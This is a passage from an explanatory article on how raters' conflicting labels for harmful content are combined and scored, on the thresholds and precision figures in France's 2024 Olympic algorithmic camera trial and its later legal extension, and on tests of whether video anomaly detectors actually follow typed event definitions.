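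All three models are long out of date, and it is unclear whether anyone has asked models from 2025 or 2026 the same two questions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still uses the GPT-4 answers about the man at the door as its example of the problem. The closest recent work may be a study in *VESSI* by Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), who gave four small models three versions of a question about frames from UCF-Crime, the collection of crime videos described earlier. For fighting, the three versions were whether the model sees an act of fighting, whether the frame shows something that "could be interpreted" as fighting, and whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that it shows fighting or its consequences. These versions set different standards of proof, but none covers what anyone should do about the fight.

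Instructions to models can also either ask for the model's own view or set a fixed policy. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) includes one prompt that tells a model to apply its "own knowledge of what constitutes deviant behavior", and another that lists what counts, including fighting, shootings and car accidents. With the first prompt, a customer has no written definition to check, and replacing the model could change what the detector flags as deviant.

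## Combining conflicting labels into one target

Raters sometimes give conflicting answers however a developer words the question, but most training methods need one target for each example. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) lists majority voting, averaging and expert adjudication as common ways to get one. Developers can also label an example positive if any rater flags it, predict each rater's answer separately, or choose a jury of raters to decide the label.

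### Ten raters and one comment

Suppose a comment under a news story about a refugee camp jokes that the camp needs pest control. Ten raters read it, three of whom are refugees. All three refugees flag it as harmful, and so does one of the other seven raters.

| Method | Rule | Result for this comment | Refugees' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmful if more than half the raters flag it | Harmless (4 of 10) | 30% |
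| Any rater flags | Harmful if at least one rater flags it | Harmful | Any one rater is enough |
| Expert adjudication | If raters disagree, an expert decides | Depends on the expert | None, unless the expert is a refugee |
| Soft label | The target is the share of raters who flag it | 0.4 | 30% |
| One output per rater | Predict every rater's label, then take a vote | Harmless (4 of 10), if the predictions are right | 30% |
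| Jury, two of five seats for refugees | Predict the votes of many such juries and take the median verdict | Harmless (43% of juries flag it) | 40% |
| Jury, three of five seats for refugees | The same | Harmful (every jury flags it) | 60% |

Majority vote protects the label from one careless rater, but it gives this comment the same label as one that nobody flagged. The result also depends on which raters are recruited. If six of the ten had been refugees with the same opinion, the comment would have been labeled harmful. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues add that when two posts contain the same phrase, one may go to raters who mostly find it offensive and the other to raters who mostly don't. The model then has to learn from contradictory examples.

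If a single flag is enough to label a comment harmful, a refugee's flag decides the label, but so does a flag from anyone who misreads the comment. Suppose each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, independently. With ten raters, about 40% of harmless comments would get at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with about 14% with three raters. A developer who hires more raters therefore gets a stricter detector under the same policy.

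Expert adjudication replaces the labels of several raters with one expert's judgment. An expert who knows the slang can catch a coded insult that most raters missed, but the choice of expert may determine the label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech.

A soft label keeps the split as a number. The model gives the comment a probability p of being harmful, and training tries to reduce

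loss = −[0.4 × log(p) + 0.6 × log(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.4. With the majority label, the loss is −log(1 − p), which keeps falling as p approaches 0, so training pushes the model to be certain that the comment is harmless. But the soft label still gives each rater a tenth of the weight, and with a threshold of 0.5 the verdict is the same as in a majority vote. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the comment. The soft label also loses track of who objected, since four flags from unrelated people would produce the same 0.4.

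### One output for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues preserved disagreements among raters by training a model with a separate output for each rater. The outputs share the layers that process the text, and each learns from the posts its rater labeled. For a new post, the model predicts each rater's label and takes the majority vote.

A model with a separate output for each rater was tested on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labeled for hate speech, about three to a post. It scored 59.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision with recall (the share of hateful posts that a detector finds), while a model that learned from majority labels scored 57.3. Separate outputs raised precision from about 50% to 59% but lowered recall from 69% to 60%, so the detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate. Results on six emotions were mixed,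 partly because many raters had labeled too few examples for the model to learn their habits.

This method doesn't change the result for the refugee comment if each of the ten predictions gets an equal vote. Its advantage is that it keeps the predictions, so someone can count them differently.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide whose predictions count. Their method works like this:

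1. A model learns how each rater in a dataset tends to label, much as a film service learns its customers' tastes. It uses the text, the rater's past labels and the groups the rater belongs to.
2. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics such as race, gender or politics.
3. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters and predicts how each would label the comment. It then takes a majority vote, or an average if the labels are on a scale.
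4. It repeats this with many different juries, 100 in the tests, and returns the median verdict.

If refugees have two of the five seats, a jury flags the pest control joke only when the one other rater who objected gets one of the remaining three. That happens in three of every seven juries, so the median verdict is "harmless". If refugees have three seats, every jury flags the joke. The developer can also vary the seats by subject, for example by adding women when a post is about women, but somebody then has to decide what each post is about.

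Gordon and colleagues tested the method on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. A model given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, and one also given each rater's identity was off by 0.61. The standard model's error was larger for Black raters (1.12) than for white raters (0.87), but the model given raters' identities nearly closed this gap (0.65 and 0.60).

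Sixteen content moderators then composed juries for an imaginary platform. Their juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-white people found among the dataset's raters. On average, the juries reversed the standard classifier's verdict on 13.6% of comments, and the original raters had tended to disagree about these comments. The comparison changed the model as well as the jury, so some reversals may be due to the model rather than the choice of jurors.

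The people on such a jury don't read the comment. Software predicts their votes, and it will sometimes get them wrong, since a juror may have labeled only 20 comments. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a developer could select racist jurors, deliberately or by accident, and that a platform could use the jury to evade blame for its own decisions. They recommend making the jury's composition public, which seems like the minimum a platform should do.

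### The HateXplain reanalysis

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of posts that crowdworkers labeled as hateful, offensive or normal, along with the words that led to each label. Three raters labeled each post, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses this dataset to test whether keeping disagreement makes a detector more accurate. The researchers trained one version of BERT, an older language model, on majority labels, another on soft labels, and a third with separate outputs for 106 raters, which they averaged.

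| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 points |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 points |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 points |

The researchers apparently counted a prediction as correct if it matched the majority label. If so, the gap measures how much harder it is to predict that label when the raters split two to one. Some gap is almost inevitable, because three other raters might easily have split the other way. The gap doesn't measure the silencing of outvoted raters, since a model that always predicted the outvoted rater's label would score zero on these posts and have the widest gap of any.

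The third model may also be less of a failure than it looks. It averages predictions for 106 raters, but its score depends on the three who labeled each post, so it could represent raters as a whole better than the other models and still score worse.

"Minority" in the paper's title means a rater who was outvoted two to one. HateXplain has no information about the raters' backgrounds, so nobody can tell whether the outvoted raters belonged to a minority group or shared any values.

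The highlighted words are the researchers' best evidence that the outvoted raters had different standards and hadn't just misread the posts. When two raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they usually highlighted many of the same words, so they were probably reacting to the same thing. But one of them could still have misunderstood the categories. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a model had disagreed with the label, and found problems in 335. Since they checked only those posts, this isn't an error rate for the whole dataset, but it makes bad labels a serious alternative explanation for the disagreement between raters.

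*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* also stresses that 42.6% of the disagreements in its test set were between "hateful" and "offensive". In the other 57.4%, at least one rater chose "normal", so most of the disagreements were about whether the post was objectionable at all.

The data do support a narrower claim, that the model trained on majority labels was more confident when it was wrong about posts that split raters between "hateful" and "offensive". It gave its wrong answers on these posts an average probability of 71%, compared with 50% for the model with separate outputs, although averaging 106 predictions tends to lower confidence anyway. A moderator who relied on the majority-label model would get little warning of its mistakes.

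*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues that majority voting typically favors a Western, white and male perspective. HateXplain can't be used to test that claim. The jury study provides better evidence, at least for American ratings of toxicity, because the standard model had a larger error for Black raters.

### Scoring against individual raters

A detector that calls the pest control joke harmless gets full marks against the majority label, though four of the ten raters disagree. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, compare each verdict with the individual raters' views instead. They first try to remove slips, because people who see the same comment twice sometimes contradict themselves. If this happens with a share r of repeated comments, the chance p that any one label is a slip is

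p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For comments in Jigsaw's toxicity data that split raters about 60 to 40, r was 0.29, so p is about 0.18. With two possible labels, the corrected share of raters who hold a view is (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p). This correction raises the share who consider the joke harmless from 60% to about 65%, and the remaining 35% count as real disagreement.

The scores fell sharply. A popular model for the Jigsaw data had an AUROC of 0.97 against majority labels but only 0.73 against individual raters. Even an imaginary detector that always matched the majority would score 0.73. Its recall would be 49%, which means that about half of the individual "toxic" judgments concerned comments that the majority considered harmless. (The 0.73 isn't a strict ceiling. AUROC rewards good ranking, so a detector that scored comments by the share of people who object would do better than one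 that only answers yes or no.)

The researchers also calculated the plain accuracy of such a majority-matching detector on other tasks. It would match 63% of individual judgments of whether articles are credible, 80% of ratings of adult content, and 99.7% of judgments of which sense of a word a sentence uses. The low scores therefore come from contested questions, and a better model wouldn't help much. This scoring method still gives each rater one vote, which Gordon and colleagues concede disadvantages minorities.

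Researchers now hold competitions, called shared tasks, in predicting how raters will disagree. The scoring method can change who wins. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a 2023 contest on sexist tweets with six raters per tweet. The team that came first when scored against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the full spread of labels.

Predicting individual raters' answers is harder still. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 15 teams and datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. In the irony task, always guessing the most common label gave an error rate of 31.6%, compared with 28.9% for the best system. No other system did significantly better than that baseline. The winning system gained a lot from seeing examples of a rater's earlier answers and almost nothing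 from demographics, though a smaller model benefited from knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity. This edition had no dataset on harmful content. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the answers of new raters.

Soft labels have had mixed results too. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had native speakers label them for sexism. Soft labels brought their models' predictions closer to the raters' labels on comments the raters disagreed on, but further from them on unanimous ones. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a clearer gain. With soft labels, the model found 71% of the political arguments that leave something unstated, up from 61%, although the researchers had also changed the training objective.

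### Whether this only postpones the choice

If 40% of raters call a comment harmful, a platform still has to either delete it or leave it up. Gordon and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reproduce the raters' split perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject. This objection is largely right about soft labels with a threshold of 0.5, which produce the same decision as a majority vote, and it also applies to separate outputs combined by an equal vote.

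It matters, however, who chooses how to combine the labels and whether anyone can revisit that choice. With majority voting, the people who build the dataset decide, often without thinking of it as a decision, and a later user who has only the final labels can't undo it. If the individual labels are kept, a refugee charity running a forum and a general news site can weigh the same ten labels differently without paying for new ones, and critics can ask each to justify its weights. As with editable policies, though, many customers may just keep the default.

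Platforms also have options between deleting a comment and leaving it alone. For example, they could show it behind a warning when 30% of raters would object and delete it only when 80% would.

Predicted disagreement can also help decide which cases a person should review. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured uncertainty by multiplying the share of raters predicted to flag a post by the share predicted not to, which gives a number between 0 and 0.25. This number averaged 0.05 when their model was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. The pest control joke would score 0.24, so it would go to a moderator.

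This may not work everywhere. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither soft labels nor separate outputs reliably identified the contested comments in their data. A platform with posts as divisive as HateXplain's would also have to send nearly half of them to moderators.

The moderator must also give one answer, but can read the rest of the thread and consider why the refugees objected. To do that, the moderator needs the system to report who was likely to object, not just a score of 0.4. Storing such details is risky because raters' private traits, such as sexual orientation, could leak, as Gordon and colleagues warn in the jury study. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping raters by how often they agree, which wouldn't require recording those traits. But a moderator told only that "cluster 3" objected wouldn't know that the joke was about the people who objected.

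## Setting zones and alert thresholds in the French Olympic camera trial

Someone watching hundreds of station cameras has much less time to check a borderline case than a moderator who can read the rest of a comment thread, so how often the software alerts them matters a great deal. That depends on zones and thresholds that people set beforehand, usually out of public view. France's camera trial for the 2024 Paris Olympics is an exception, because the law required an official evaluation. The resulting report, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers the software from its legal basis to its use in the control room. The committee included members of parliament and independent experts, but also representatives of the police and transport companies that used the software and supplied most of the figures.

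### From the law to the camera

A law of May 19, 2023 let police and transport companies run software on live camera footage to protect sports, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The software could only alert staff to "predetermined events". It could not use facial recognition or process other biometric data, and an alert alone could not justify a decision about an individual. France's Constitutional Council accepted the scheme partly because a decree would specify in advance which events the software could flag.

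The government's decree of August 2023 listed eight events, based on a national risk analysis that 25 public and private bodies had contributed to. None is defined by a type of person or an intention, which makes the list far easier to defend than "suspicious behavior". But several entries need a number or a judgment that the decree doesn't supply. For example, it covers crowd density that is "too high" without giving a figure, and "sensitive" zones without defining them.

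The interior ministry then bought software from private companies. Its tender required bidders to detect three of the eight events and made four others optional. In its account of the tender, the committee doesn't mention the eighth, movement in the wrong direction.

| Event in the decree | Tender | Who tried it | Committee's view of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden or sensitive zone | Required | All four operators | Generally satisfactory |
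| Excessive crowd density | Required | All four | Generally satisfactory |
| Crowd movement | Required | All four | Uncertain, because there were so few alerts |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Not mentioned | Paris police, Cannes | Generally satisfactory |
| Abandoned object | Optional | SNCF, RATP, Cannes | Very uneven |
| Weapon | Optional | Cannes | Poor at first, then better |
| Fire | Optional | Paris police, Cannes | Very poor |
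| Person on the ground after a fall | Optional | Paris police (setup only), Cannes | Very poor |

The four operators were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transit company RATP and the city of Cannes. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at 33 events, with about 800 cameras at most. Wintics supplied the software to all of them except Cannes, which used a rival company, Videtics. Wintics chose not to offer weapon detection because it thought its software wasn't good enough. As a result, the Paris operators couldn't use the software to detect guns, although attacks by lone gunmen were among the most serious risks in the government's analysis.

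The companies had trained their models on short video clips labeled by whether they showed a given event, such as a fall. The ministry ruled out software that kept learning in use. After delivery, operators could improve results mainly by choosing better cameras and changing the settings. For each camera, they picked the events to detect, drew one or more polygons on the picture, and set limits such as the number of people per square meter. A ministry official had to supervise this work. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorize live use at each public event, but not the setup.

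Even drawing a polygon around a railway track is difficult, because a camera flattens the scene and the head and torso of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. If the zone covers the whole track, the software flags that person, but if the operator shrinks it, the software may miss someone who is in danger because they are sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the track. SNCF also had trouble at first with passengers getting on and off trains, because the software couldn't separate the outline of the train from the forbidden zone around it.

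### How the operators redefined the events

"Crowd movement" in the decree presumably means something like a stampede. The software could mistake a group of people walking in the same direction at an ordinary pace for one, so the operators often chose very strict settings to avoid such alerts. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics, though it had received one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF recorded only two crowd movements and concluded that it couldn't judge the software's performance.

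The operators also often set a high density limit, such as more than ten people at over five per square meter. Cannes received no density alerts during its film festival. SNCF reported that its density alerts during the Olympics were 100% correct, but there were only five.

Strict settings also cause more misses, which the operators rarely measured. To find them, someone has to compare the footage with the alerts. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for sample checks, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally. SNCF later reviewed its incident reports and found no event that the software should have caught. That is mildly reassuring, though the review couldn't reveal incidents that nobody reported. When crowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon on July 30, none of the cameras set up to detect density was positioned to capture it.

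Cannes, by contrast, had too many alarms. Its 17 cameras produced 37,194 during the 13 days of the festival, or about one every 30 seconds, day and night, for a single officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required a visit to the scene. The weapon detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, but missed some of the guns police officers were carrying. For later events the city chose better-placed cameras and raised the alert threshold, which staff called a decisive improvement. By the Christmas market the software was detecting soldiers' rifles and children's toy guns. The one alarm that sent officers to check was for a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

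"Abandoned" was the hardest word to define. The committee gives the example of a suitcase with nobody beside it for a minute. The software may treat the suitcase as abandoned when its owner is standing just outside the picture, or sitting down in clothes the same color as the floor. In a busy station it may also treat an abandoned bag as attended, because it isn't allowed to recognize people and so can't tell the owner from a stranger who stops next to the bag.

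Each operator therefore made its own rules about which objects mattered. SNCF counted an object as potentially relevant if it hid its contents, like a suitcase or an opaque trash bag, or if it was dangerous in itself, like a gas cylinder. A bucket or a broom didn't count. The Paris police didn't use this detector because they thought it would be little use on the street.

The software also sometimes mistook people sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. The committee considered this more serious than confusing a bag with a bench, but it doesn't say how often it happened. The control room can dismiss such an alert, but the alert could also bring security staff to someone who is just sitting there. As with loitering, a longer time limit would prevent alerts about travelers resting for a few minutes, but not about someone who spends the day in the same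 corner.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

If a maintenance worker walks along a track, the intrusion detector should raise an alert, because a person is in the forbidden zone. But the worker is allowed to be there. The Comité d'évaluation calls such an alert an operational false positive, meaning that the event matches the settings but is of no interest to the staff. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as taking a puddle for a bag.

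The software's precision depends heavily on whether a correct alert must also be relevant to SNCF. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 abandoned-object alerts. The software was wrong in 168, usually because it had flagged station furniture (94) or something like a reflection or a puddle (35). The other 102 were technically correct, for a precision of 38%. But 81 of those were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered only 21 alerts relevant, which lowers precision to 8%.

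RATP's figures for the Olympics show an even wider gap:

| Operator and event | Alerts | Technically correct | Relevant | Technical precision | Operational precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 21 | 38% | 8% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 2 | 22% | 1.0% |
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 | 79% | 0.7% |
| RATP, density | 346 | 305 | 1 | 88% | 0.3% |

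Of RATP's three detectors, the one for density had the highest technical precision and the lowest operational precision, while the one for abandoned objects had the reverse. This could easily be chance, since only one density alert and two object alerts were relevant. Still, a company that chose a detector on technical precision alone might buy one that accurately detects things its staff don't need to know about.

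The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SNCF and RATP meant different things by "relevant". SNCF mostly looked at the kind of object. RATP's 14 relevant alerts match the number its staff passed on to the security control room, so RATP apparently counted an alert only if somebody thought it might need a response. The committee attributes the low number to the many security and crowd-management teams already in the stations. If a team was already dealing with a crowded platform, staff had no reason to pass on the alert. The same alert could have been useful in an ordinary week with fewer people on duty. Operational precision therefore depends on staffing as well as software, and figures from the Olympics may be a poor guide to other times.

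The Paris police had the most favorable results. During the Paralympics they recorded 431 detections, mostly of crowd density, and said 55 of them (13%) had led the command room to act. They kept no such statistics during the Olympics, saying officers weren't yet familiar enough with the software.

The committee reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but by its other figures the share was at most 78%. SNCF had 102 correct object alerts and 5 correct density alerts during the Games. It had 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events at which it used the software. Even if all 660 had come during the Olympics, the total would be 767.

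### Why a threshold is a value choice

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gave a general reason to doubt that an engineer could find the right threshold just by studying the data. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values, so accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment.

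An alert is a similar decision. Let p be the probability that the event is real, C_FP the cost of a false alert and C_FN the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Raising the alert is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance that a bag is abandoned. If missing an abandoned bag is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 1% and the system should raise an alert. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and it should not. Two operators who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about the alert because they weigh the two errors differently.

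The same reasoning also works backwards. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts, 21 were relevant and 249 were not. If staff would otherwise have missed all 21 objects, the alerts as a whole were worth having only if missing a relevant object is at least 249/21, or about 12, times as bad as checking an irrelevant alert. For RATP's intrusion alerts, the ratio is 1,535/11, or about 140. Those alerts could still be worth having, since a person on the tracks could die. If a check takes a minute, the checks would take staff a little over two hours for each relevant intrusion. These ratios are averages, and the least certain alerts are harder to justify because they are less likely to be relevant.

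RATP's setting for crowd movement was a speed rather than a probability, but it involves the same trade-off between false alerts and misses. By choosing a speed that produced no alerts, RATP acted as if false alerts were the bigger worry. This may have been reasonable, since the stations had so many staff who would probably notice a stampede anyway. It would be harder to defend in an unstaffed station at night.

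How much an error matters also depends on the circumstances. One false alert an hour is a minor nuisance, but at one every 30 seconds, officers fall behind and may stop paying attention to alerts. A miss matters only if an alert would have made a difference. SNCF didn't use the software in stations where nobody could arrive in time, since an alert about someone crossing the tracks is useless if the nearest guard is several minutes away. For such stations, C_FN in the formula is zero and the threshold is 1, so the system should never raise an alert.

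The threshold also depends on whose burdens the formula includes. A control room naturally counts its own staff's time. But false alarms also burden a homeless person who has to deal with a guard because the software misclassified them as a suitcase, and passengers whose station closes because of a harmless bag. Including those burdens raises C_FP and therefore the threshold. Including passengers' fear of bombs might raise C_FN and lower the threshold. More footage would make the estimate of p more accurate, but it wouldn't show how to weigh these people's interests against each other.

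The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A camera company could likewise supply only a score and let the operator choose the threshold. This is sensible, because the operator knows the station and has to answer for what its staff do. But the operator then has to make the value judgment, and the company has already made some of its own, such as which clips to label as a fall. The French decree similarly left the thresholds to the operators. If a government wants the public to be able to dispute them, it could require operators to publish each threshold with the reasons for it.

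### Whether to continue the trial

Users of the software argue that they have too many cameras to watch. SNCF has about 70,000 and only a few dozen people to watch them, so nobody sees most of the footage live. According to the Comité d'évaluation, intrusion detection was particularly useful at night and in large areas without permanent patrols. At Vaires-sur-Marne, one of the Olympic venues, the police used it to watch the closed-off far bank of the river, where officers on bicycles could respond quickly. RATP halved its response time after an alert. Results also improved as operators learned to choose cameras and settings, which suggests that tests lasting a few days underestimated the software. The committee found that staff generally had high expectations of the software and confidence in it.

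Very few alerts led to action that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The committee counted one such intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, three of them before the Games. RATP reported a few. The committee called this number extremely low given the resources involved. The ministry paid about €880,000 for the software, which doesn't include the cost of the operators' own staff. The Olympics were a poor test because the authorities had sent so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers that the software had little left to find. Overall, the committee judged the software's operational value "limited but real".

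The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to extend the trial. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued similarly that the preparations had been too rushed and that starting late again would produce the same problems. This is a fair reason for another trial, but inconclusive results can justify any number of extensions unless somebody decides in advance what result would end the trial. A second trial should also count missed events on a sample of footage, or it may be just as inconclusive. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale claimed that the trial had demonstrated the software's usefulness, which is more than the evaluation supports.

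In June 2024 the CNCDH, France's national human rights commission, also warned that people tend to follow a computer's recommendations, so staff who are supposed to supervise the software may end up carrying out its instructions. RATP reported that its staff passed on only 14 of 2,085 alerts, which suggests that they didn't simply follow the software. But they worked in a dedicated room, checked doubtful cases in pairs and knew that they were taking part in an experiment, so a tired operator working alone might behave differently.

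The alert's design may matter too. The software showed staff which camera had detected which kind of event, but didn't mark the person or object in the picture. RATP would have liked it to, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without being influenced. Leaving out the marking partly answers the CNCDH, but it also makes false alerts harder to understand.

Another critic, quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), argued that private firms create the algorithms without any real public control and that this makes policing more subjective. The state had some control, since a national laboratory tested the products before the purchase and officials supervised the setup. The objection is stronger for the training, which the companies did on their own before delivery.

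The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net opposes the technology altogether. Its *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes software that analyzes behavior to find "suspicious" people, and accuses politicians of introducing it in small steps to avoid a real public debate. The description doesn't fit the Olympic trial very well, because the eight events didn't include suspicious behavior and a detector that reacts to anyone on the tracks isn't judging their intentions. The accusation about small steps has held up better, because parliament has since widened the trial considerably.

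### The law in late 2026

The original trial ended on March 31, 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had nothing to do with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a submission to the Council on another law. Parliament later revived the trial, to run until 2027, as part of its preparations for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

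In 2026 the government proposed a further extension in RIPOST, a broad public order bill. Socialist members had it deleted in committee that June. *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026) cited the evaluation of the Olympic trial as a reason. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale sought to restore the extension, which survived into the final law. Parliament adopted the law in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on August 14, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

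According to La Quadrature du Net, article 50 of the new law extends the trial to 2030 and lets operators use the software beyond events such as concerts and matches. They can also use it around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Each authorization can last three months, up from one under the 2023 law, and can be renewed for as long as the threat lasts. La Quadrature du Net thinks this could make the surveillance almost permanent. It adds that the authorities have interpreted "exposed" broadly, applying it to Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches.

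Outside the trial, the rules remain strict. The city of Nice had used software to detect cars parked illegally outside schools and alert the municipal police. In *Nice*, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that no law allowed this. The law permits ordinary cameras in public places but doesn't mention algorithms, and the court held that this omission doesn't amount to permission. Parked cars are a clear target for a detector, so the ruling doesn't depend on whether the category is vague. Parliament also left out of the RIPOST law a proposal to legalize software that analyzes customers' movements in supermarkets, though La Quadrature du Net says that many shops use it anyway.

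A ministerial order will determine which buildings the extended trial covers. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net wrote that the list was still unknown, and that it was unclear which companies would supply the software or whether the evaluation committee would continue.

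## Testing whether a detector follows its definition

An operator that raises a speed limit, as RATP did, can expect fewer alerts, but a customer who types a definition in words can't be as sure that the software is using it. Suppose a station operator types "smoking" and the detector flags a man smoking on the platform. The detector might have flagged him without that definition, because smokers were rare in its training footage.

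An operator can test whether a detector follows its definition by changing the definition and running the same clip again. If a clip of someone smoking triggers an alert, replacing "smoking" with "fighting" in the definition should make the alert disappear. If it doesn't, the detector isn't using the definition. Other edits, such as changing the order in which "smoking" and "fighting" are listed, should make no difference. If the verdict changes anyway, the text is affecting the detector, but the detector isn't following it. A good test therefore includes both kinds of edit, as the training data for *SingGuard* does.

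### Video

Liu and colleagues tested LaGoVAD, their detector that accepts typed definitions, by changing which of a dataset's events counted as anomalies. Song and Lee (2026) show in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* that a detector can do well on this test while ignoring the definition completely, which they call definition blindness.

The test compares the requested events with all other frames, the non-targets. If the definition covers shootings and explosions, the non-targets include fights and robberies, but also every frame in which nothing happens. Song and Lee wrote five definitions for UCF-Crime, each covering seven of the 13 event types, and uneventful frames made up 96.4% of the non-targets. A detector can therefore get most comparisons right by giving any kind of trouble a high score, whether or not the definition covers it.

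AUROC compares every target frame with every non-target frame, so the overall figure is a weighted average of two others:

overall = (share of normal frames × AUROC against normal frames) + (share of other anomalies × AUROC against other anomalies)

For LaGoVAD on UCF-Crime, with AUROC as a percentage, this gives

0.964 × 80.8 + 0.036 × 49.9 = 79.7

The 79.7 is respectable, but the 49.9 means LaGoVAD was no better than chance at telling the requested events from other anomalies. Doing this perfectly would have raised its overall score only to about 81.5.

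Song and Lee also tested a part of LaGoVAD that runs before the model uses the definition, so it gives a clip the same scores whatever the user types. On XD-Violence, another video dataset, this part scored 84.7 on the test with changing definitions, while the full model scored 85.9.

Song and Lee propose three measures that a detector can't score well on if it ignores its definition. The table gives results on UCF-Crime for LaGoVAD, InternVL3 (a general model for images and text) and DeCoS, Song and Lee's own remedy.

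| Measure | What it compares, using shootings as the example | LaGoVAD | InternVL3 | DeCoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-Disc | Under the definition "shooting", how well the scores separate shootings from other anomalies (50 is chance) | 45.2 | 64.9 | 76.1 |
| ΔDC-Det | How many points better the scores separate shootings from normal footage under "shooting" than under other definitions | 0.0 | 14.5 | 30.0 |
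| ΔDC-Sel | In a clip with a shooting and an explosion, how many points better the scores pick out the shooting under "shooting" than under "explosion" | −0.2 | 26.7 | 39.1 |

On the second and third measures, a detector that ignores the definition gets exactly zero, however good it is at spotting trouble.

DeCoS scores each definition relative to the others. If a frame matches "shooting" at 0.30, "explosion" at 0.24 and "fighting" at 0.12, DeCoS subtracts the average, 0.22, which leaves 0.08, 0.02 and −0.10. This removes what the three definitions share, such as panic and people running. DeCoS then multiplies the results by a general anomaly score from a separate detector, so a quiet frame scores near zero under every definition. A trained component also adjusts the matches, partly by learning from clips that contain more than one event.

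On the older test, DeCoS scored 78.5 on UCF-Crime, slightly below LaGoVAD. A customer who compared only those scores might have picked the detector that doesn't follow their definition.

DeCoS still makes many mistakes, with a score of 76.1, though some may be unavoidable because each video has only one label and a robbery can look a lot like an assault. Someone also has to choose the competing definitions. If a gunman robs a shop, "robbery" and "shooting" both fit, and each lowers the other's score.

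The third measure mostly used artificial clips, which the researchers made by combining two videos. They found only 43 videos in XD-Violence in which two kinds of event occur at separate times. On these, DeCoS scored 36.1 and LaGoVAD 1.2, while InternVL3 fell to −2.6, from 36.2 on the artificial clips. With so few videos, the exact figures don't mean much, but a general model's good result on artificial clips may not carry over to a real camera.

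Song and Lee also replaced event names with descriptions, and DeCoS still did far better than LaGoVAD. However, all the definitions referred to events already in the datasets, and none used the phrase "acting suspiciously".

### Text

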